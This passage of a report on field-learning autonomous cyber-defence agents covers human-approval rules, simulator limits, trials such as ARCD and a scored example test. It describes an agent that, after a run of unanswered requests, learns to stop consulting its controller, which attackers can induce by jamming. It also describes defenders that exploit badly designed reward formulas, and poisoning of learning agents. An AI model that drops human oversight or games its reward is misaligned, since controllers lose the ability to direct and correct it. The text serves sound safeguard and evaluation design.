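The memorandum covers AI throughout national security, not only in weapons. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. An attacker who poisons a learning agent arguably makes such a modification. On a strict reading, the requirement would therefore bar an agent from learning in the field without strong protection against poisoning. The memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, which they cannot do remotely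 while a vehicle is out of contact.

Another Pentagon instruction, which took effect in September 2026, requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction concerns software development, so it may not cover an agent that adjusts its own policy in the field. If it does, an agent cut off from human reviewers could prepare changes to those functions but not use them.

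The department is more permissive about defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services are not allowed to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and that commanders should also weigh the risk of delay. These rules do not address learning, but a similar test could separate an agent's routine adjustments from changes that need approval.

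### When the controller does not answer

Kott and colleagues want a human controller to be able to observe, direct and modify the agent whenever communications allow. If the agent gets no reply to a request, it decides for itself, as in the 28-second scenario.

Learning could undermine this arrangement. Suppose a Q-learning agent assigns a value of 0.5 to asking for instructions and 0.2 to acting alone, and receives a reward of −0.2 for each unanswered request because of the lost time. With a step size of 0.1, the agent stops asking after six unanswered requests. It may then keep acting alone after the radio works again. An attacker could teach it this habit by jamming the radio. Kott and his co-authors warn against an agent learning that requests are generally fruitless, so learning should not be able to change the rule that the agent must ask or how long it must wait.

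Limits on dangerous actions need the same protection. If they are part of the learned policy, a bad update can remove them. For systems with lethal weapons, the appendix suggests keeping the weapons physically separate, so that even a rogue agent cannot reach them. Similarly, a separate controller could block restarts of the navigation computer on the move, whatever the agent had learned.

Before departure, a commander could let the agent learn freely about easily reversed actions, but keep the authority to change its goals or its rules for deleting files. When contact returned, the agent would submit its records and new policy for review. During a long period without contact, however, a limit that turned out to be wrong would stay in force.

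A crew could help with this without knowing about malware. For example, the agent could ask the driver whether the vehicle can manage without navigation for two minutes. An unmanned vehicle has nobody on board to ask, so its commander would have to decide in advance when, if ever, the agent may override the limit.

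## How has adaptive defence been tested, and how far do the results carry over to real networks?

A commander who must decide before departure how much an agent may learn needs evidence of how it behaves when its opponent changes. Most of that evidence comes from simulators, and simulator results may not hold on a real network. These are the main kinds of test, from the least realistic to the most:

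| Kind of test | Example | What it can show about adaptation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract game | COL's game of counting compromised servers | Whether a method is bound to adapt eventually, sometimes with a proof | Whether a real network resembles the game |
| Simulator | CAGE Challenge 2 | How average results change over thousands of episodes | Whether the defender has learned quirks of the simulator |
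| Emulated network, with real software on virtual machines | FOE-Dreamer's eight machines | Whether the agent copes with real logs, delays and failed commands | Rare disasters, because episodes are slow |
| Digital twin of a particular network | COL's comparison with Snort | Whether a response works on a copy of the network | Anything that differs between the copy and the original |
| Prototype on real machines | CyberForce's Raspberry Pi devices | Whether the agent fits the hardware and its actions take effect | How real attackers would react |
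| Operational use | No known defender with a response policy from reinforcement learning | How the agent does against attackers with their own aims | What would have happened without the agent |

Tests on realistic networks run slowly, so they cover fewer episodes. The tests on emulated industrial networks took about 17 hours for 20 episodes. At that rate, the 1,000 episodes common in CAGE Challenge 2 would take about 35 days. If a defender loses a critical server in one episode out of 100, a 20-episode test has an 82% chance of missing it. It is therefore better to look for rare failures in a simulator, then check on a realistic network whether they would really happen.

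### A review of 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues reviewed how researchers apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. They found 1,603 papers and kept the 363 that had appeared at a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. They then narrowed these to the 66 whose main contribution was applying the method directly to a security problem. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 common faults. They agreed on 81.5% of their ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was unclear. Every paper had at least two of the faults, and the average paper had 5.8.

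One of the faults is a failure to deal with non-stationarity. The reviewers found this fault fully present in 23 papers (34.9%) and partly present in 13 (19.7%). The other 30 (45.5%) either handled non-stationarity adequately or studied a task without it, so it is unclear from the review how many tested a defender against a real change. The most common omission was ignoring changes in how others on the network behave, for example by assuming a fixed attacker.

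Only seven of the 66 papers in the review are about autonomous network defence. Many of the others cover detecting intrusions or disguising malware, so the review's percentages may not hold for defenders. The review also excludes systems in which several agents learn at once, although co-training is one of the main ways to avoid training against a fixed attacker.

Other faults found in the review also weaken claims about learning. In 38 papers, the researchers did not discuss how results varied between training runs, so a good score may have been luck. In 33, they did not fully show that the learned policy was responsible for the improvement, which might have come from giving the agent better information or more powerful actions. Ten papers relied on assumptions that a real deployment could not meet, and another nine relied on milder ones, such as a live supply of accurate labels.

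McFadden and his co-authors demonstrated the effect of a changed attacker in MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of CAGE Challenge 2. The policies stayed fixed during testing:

| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. Training against both attackers made the results more even but hardly improved the average, since the difference between −60.2 and −61.4 is well within the margin of error. Varied training therefore does not guarantee a better defender, at least when the amount and method of training stay the same.

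A second demonstration matters more for real networks. In the original game, the defender moves before the attacker at every step. When the researchers reversed this order, the score of a defender trained in the usual way fell from −17.2 to −72.7, although the network and the attacker were unchanged. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, so this defender had learned to depend on a rule that doesn't exist outside the simulator. The score of another defender, trained with the attacker moving first, fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order changed, so developers can avoid this weakness, but only if they test for it.

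### Making simulators more like networks

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss what a good training environment needs. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the guidance that resulted, divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from reducing a network to the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning agent needs. A perfect copy of a network would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

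Participants repeatedly complained about "magic" observations, which give the agent facts that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of the compromised machines. A magic reward, such as the CAGE formula, is as much of a problem for an agent that must keep learning after deployment. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from real detection tools, as the newer environment Cyberwheel does.

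Time is harder to model. On a real network, scanning a machine or restoring a service may take seconds or minutes, while the attacker keeps working. The network also doesn't reset after 100 steps. Some intruders wait months before they act, but an agent trained in short episodes can learn to prefer quick gains because it never experiences the later consequences. The guidance calls this an open problem and mentions one simulator, r3ace, that runs in continuous time, but so far only on a very small problem.

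Hicks and his co-authors accept fixed attackers for finding faults in an early version, but want later tests to use attackers that behave randomly, switch strategy and adapt. They also want researchers to report what happened on the network, such as which machines the attacker reached, as well as the reward, because a defender can earn a high reward by exploiting a badly designed reward formula. These recommendations are expert advice, and the paper does not test whether defenders trained in environments that follow them do better on real networks.

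In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues proposed a more ambitious test, in which researchers write a program that makes random choices about the network, the users and the attacker's TTPs. Each run produces a different case, and real logs can help set the probabilities. They argued that network defence is a collection of games whose rules are uncertain and may drift, so a test on one network against one attacker means little. The designer has to limit the range of the program's choices, because no agent could learn to handle arbitrary behaviour. A buyer can also see from those limits which conditions the test covered.

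An average over many cases can hide a serious weakness. If a defender scores −20 in the 90% of cases that resemble its training and −400 in the other 10%, its average is −58, which looks tolerable. Researchers should therefore report the unusual cases separately.

The timing of changes to the network or attacker also matters. If the program draws a new network or attacker only at the start of each episode, a defender can do well with one broad policy, without learning anything during the test. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, for example, deployed one trained agent several times, on parts of a network that differed in layout and size. This is useful evidence that one policy can work in many places, but a test of online adaptation needs rules that change while the agent is at work.

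### Trials on more realistic systems

The 2021 AICA prototype, an early attempt to turn the NATO group's design into working software, responded to an attack but did not demonstrate learning. Blakely and colleagues focused on the framework and tested few scenarios.

The team built the prototype from open-source programs, each in its own container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. This made the agent quick to build and easy to scale up. But running several containers at once could overload a small computer on a drone or weapon, and a learning component would add to the load. The team also found it hard to make the framework work with many different outside systems.

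Britain went further with Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a research programme funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Dstl. It ended in March 2025. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of the agents, and Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes more than 100 contracts worth over £20 million in total. Two of the projects reached physical equipment:

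- **A ship's control system.** BMT and Applied Data Science Partners deployed trained defenders on Dstl's stand-in for the system that manages machinery on a Royal Navy ship. Dstl wrote a layer of software to connect the agents to the equipment. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this a world first for a military industrial control system.
- **A drone.** Exalens and Frazer-Nash installed a "first aid" agent, which contains an attack until specialists can repair the damage. Early field trials showed that the agent could work with the drone's systems.

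Frazer-Nash's accounts give no success rates for either project and do not mention a change of attacker during the trials. They are evidence that a trained agent can operate real equipment, which should not be assumed, but not that it can adapt.

Much of the programme instead prepared defenders that would not learn during a conflict. BAE Systems assumed that a defender often cannot learn once deployed. Its researchers trained new attackers against fixed defenders and found that the winner of CAGE Challenge 2 was highly exploitable, which supports what Potteiger and his colleagues found with CardiffUni. Defenders trained against a growing collection of attackers were harder to exploit. This seems a sensible way to prepare an agent that will not learn in the field. If it works well enough, it also weakens the case for accepting the risks of learning after deployment.

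Another ARCD project came closer to testing adaptation. Applied Data Science Partners gave a GPT-4 agent descriptions of two simulated environments but no special training. It won 90% of its games in one and all of them in the other. It could maintain its performance when the researchers altered the environment slightly, but Frazer-Nash says that success depended on whether the model's existing knowledge was relevant.

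The defence company QinetiQ evaluated ARCD agents that other companies had trained. It tested them first in the PrimAITE simulator, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. It measured whether the network's users could achieve their missions, rather than the agents' own rewards. It compared results with no attack, with an undefended attack, and with the agent defending against the attack. It also ran the agent with no attack to see how much harm it caused by itself. This last test is especially important for an agent that keeps learning, since it may learn harmful behaviour when there are no attacks.

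QinetiQ found that differences between the two environments' setups affected the agent, and it suggested more varied training. Its public account includes no scores. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success in moving agents from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, but only after a lot of engineering work.

The newsletter, from February 2025, also mentions a planned five-day exercise in which human specialists would attack a defender on an emulated network, reacting to it in ways that a script cannot. In the United States, DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes a programme to build realistic networks, train defenders on them and publish the resulting data. The data would make it easier to compare how well agents recognise attacks, but the networks would be more useful for testing adaptation.

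### A fair test of learning in the field

None of the experiments above combines everything that an agent would face while learning during a real attack. A fair test would need five conditions:

1. **An unannounced change.** The attacker, the network or the mission changes in the middle of a run. A separate team chooses the change and its timing, so the developers cannot train for it.
2. **An attacker that reacts.** If the defender closes one route, the attacker looks for another.
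3. **No reset.** Captured machines stay captured and deleted files stay deleted until somebody repairs them.
4. **No privileged reward.** The evaluators can read the true state to score the run, but the agent learns only from what it could observe in the field.
5. **Some corrupted feedback.** A captured machine sends false reports, for instance, or the malware goes quiet after each response.

COL's comparison with Snort met only part of this standard, because the change halfway through was one that COL already had among its candidates.

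The evaluators also need to test a copy of the defender with learning switched off against the same change. Otherwise they cannot tell whether learning helped or the original policy would have coped anyway. They should repeat the test with corrupted feedback but no real change. An agent that ignores all feedback would pass this second test easily but fail the first, while one that learns from all feedback might pass the first and fail the second.

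### Scoring an invented run

Suppose a defender protects an emulated network of 20 machines. The evaluators measure damage in machine-minutes, so an attacker who controls three machines for ten minutes causes 30. The familiar attacker causes about 10 per attempt. Before the run, the evaluators decide that the defender will count as recovered once three attempts in a row cause 20 or less. The attacker then switches to a new method:

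| Attempt after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, learning defender | 90 | 70 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Damage, frozen copy | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 95 |

The learning defender recovers at the fifth attempt. At the eighth, the attacker gets around its new response, and the damage rises again for one attempt. A test that stopped after seven attempts would not have shown this second rise.

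Afterwards, the evaluators test both policies against the old attacker, with learning switched off. They also add up how long each defender put machines out of service during the run:

| Measure | Learning defender | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts before recovery | 4 | Did not recover |
| Damage in those four attempts | 245 | 360 |
| Damage in all ten attempts | 355 | 900 |
| Damage per attempt by the old attacker, afterwards | 16 | 10 |
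| Service disruption, in machine-minutes | 140 | 40 |

Four failed attempts might count as "few" by the NATO group's standard, although evaluators should also set that number in advance. Compared with the frozen copy, learning prevented 545 machine-minutes of attacker control but added 100 machine-minutes out of service. The frozen copy therefore did better if a machine being out of service harms users more than about five times as much as an attacker controlling it. The learning defender also became 60% worse against the old attacker, which will matter if that attacker returns.

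The result of a single training run could easily be a fluke, so McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five separate agents, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also recommend measures of the worst outcomes, because a ship could be relying on an agent that learned badly even if the average result is good.

Suppose that, in the test with false feedback and no real change in the attacker, the learning defender ends up 200 machine-minutes worse off than its frozen copy, counting damage and disruption equally. When the attacker really changed, it was 445 machine-minutes better off on the same measure. If those were the only two possibilities, learning would be worthwhile on average when the chance of a real change was above 200/(200 + 445), or 31%. A commander who thought the attacker was much more likely to try to mislead the agent than to use a new attack method should leave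 learning off.
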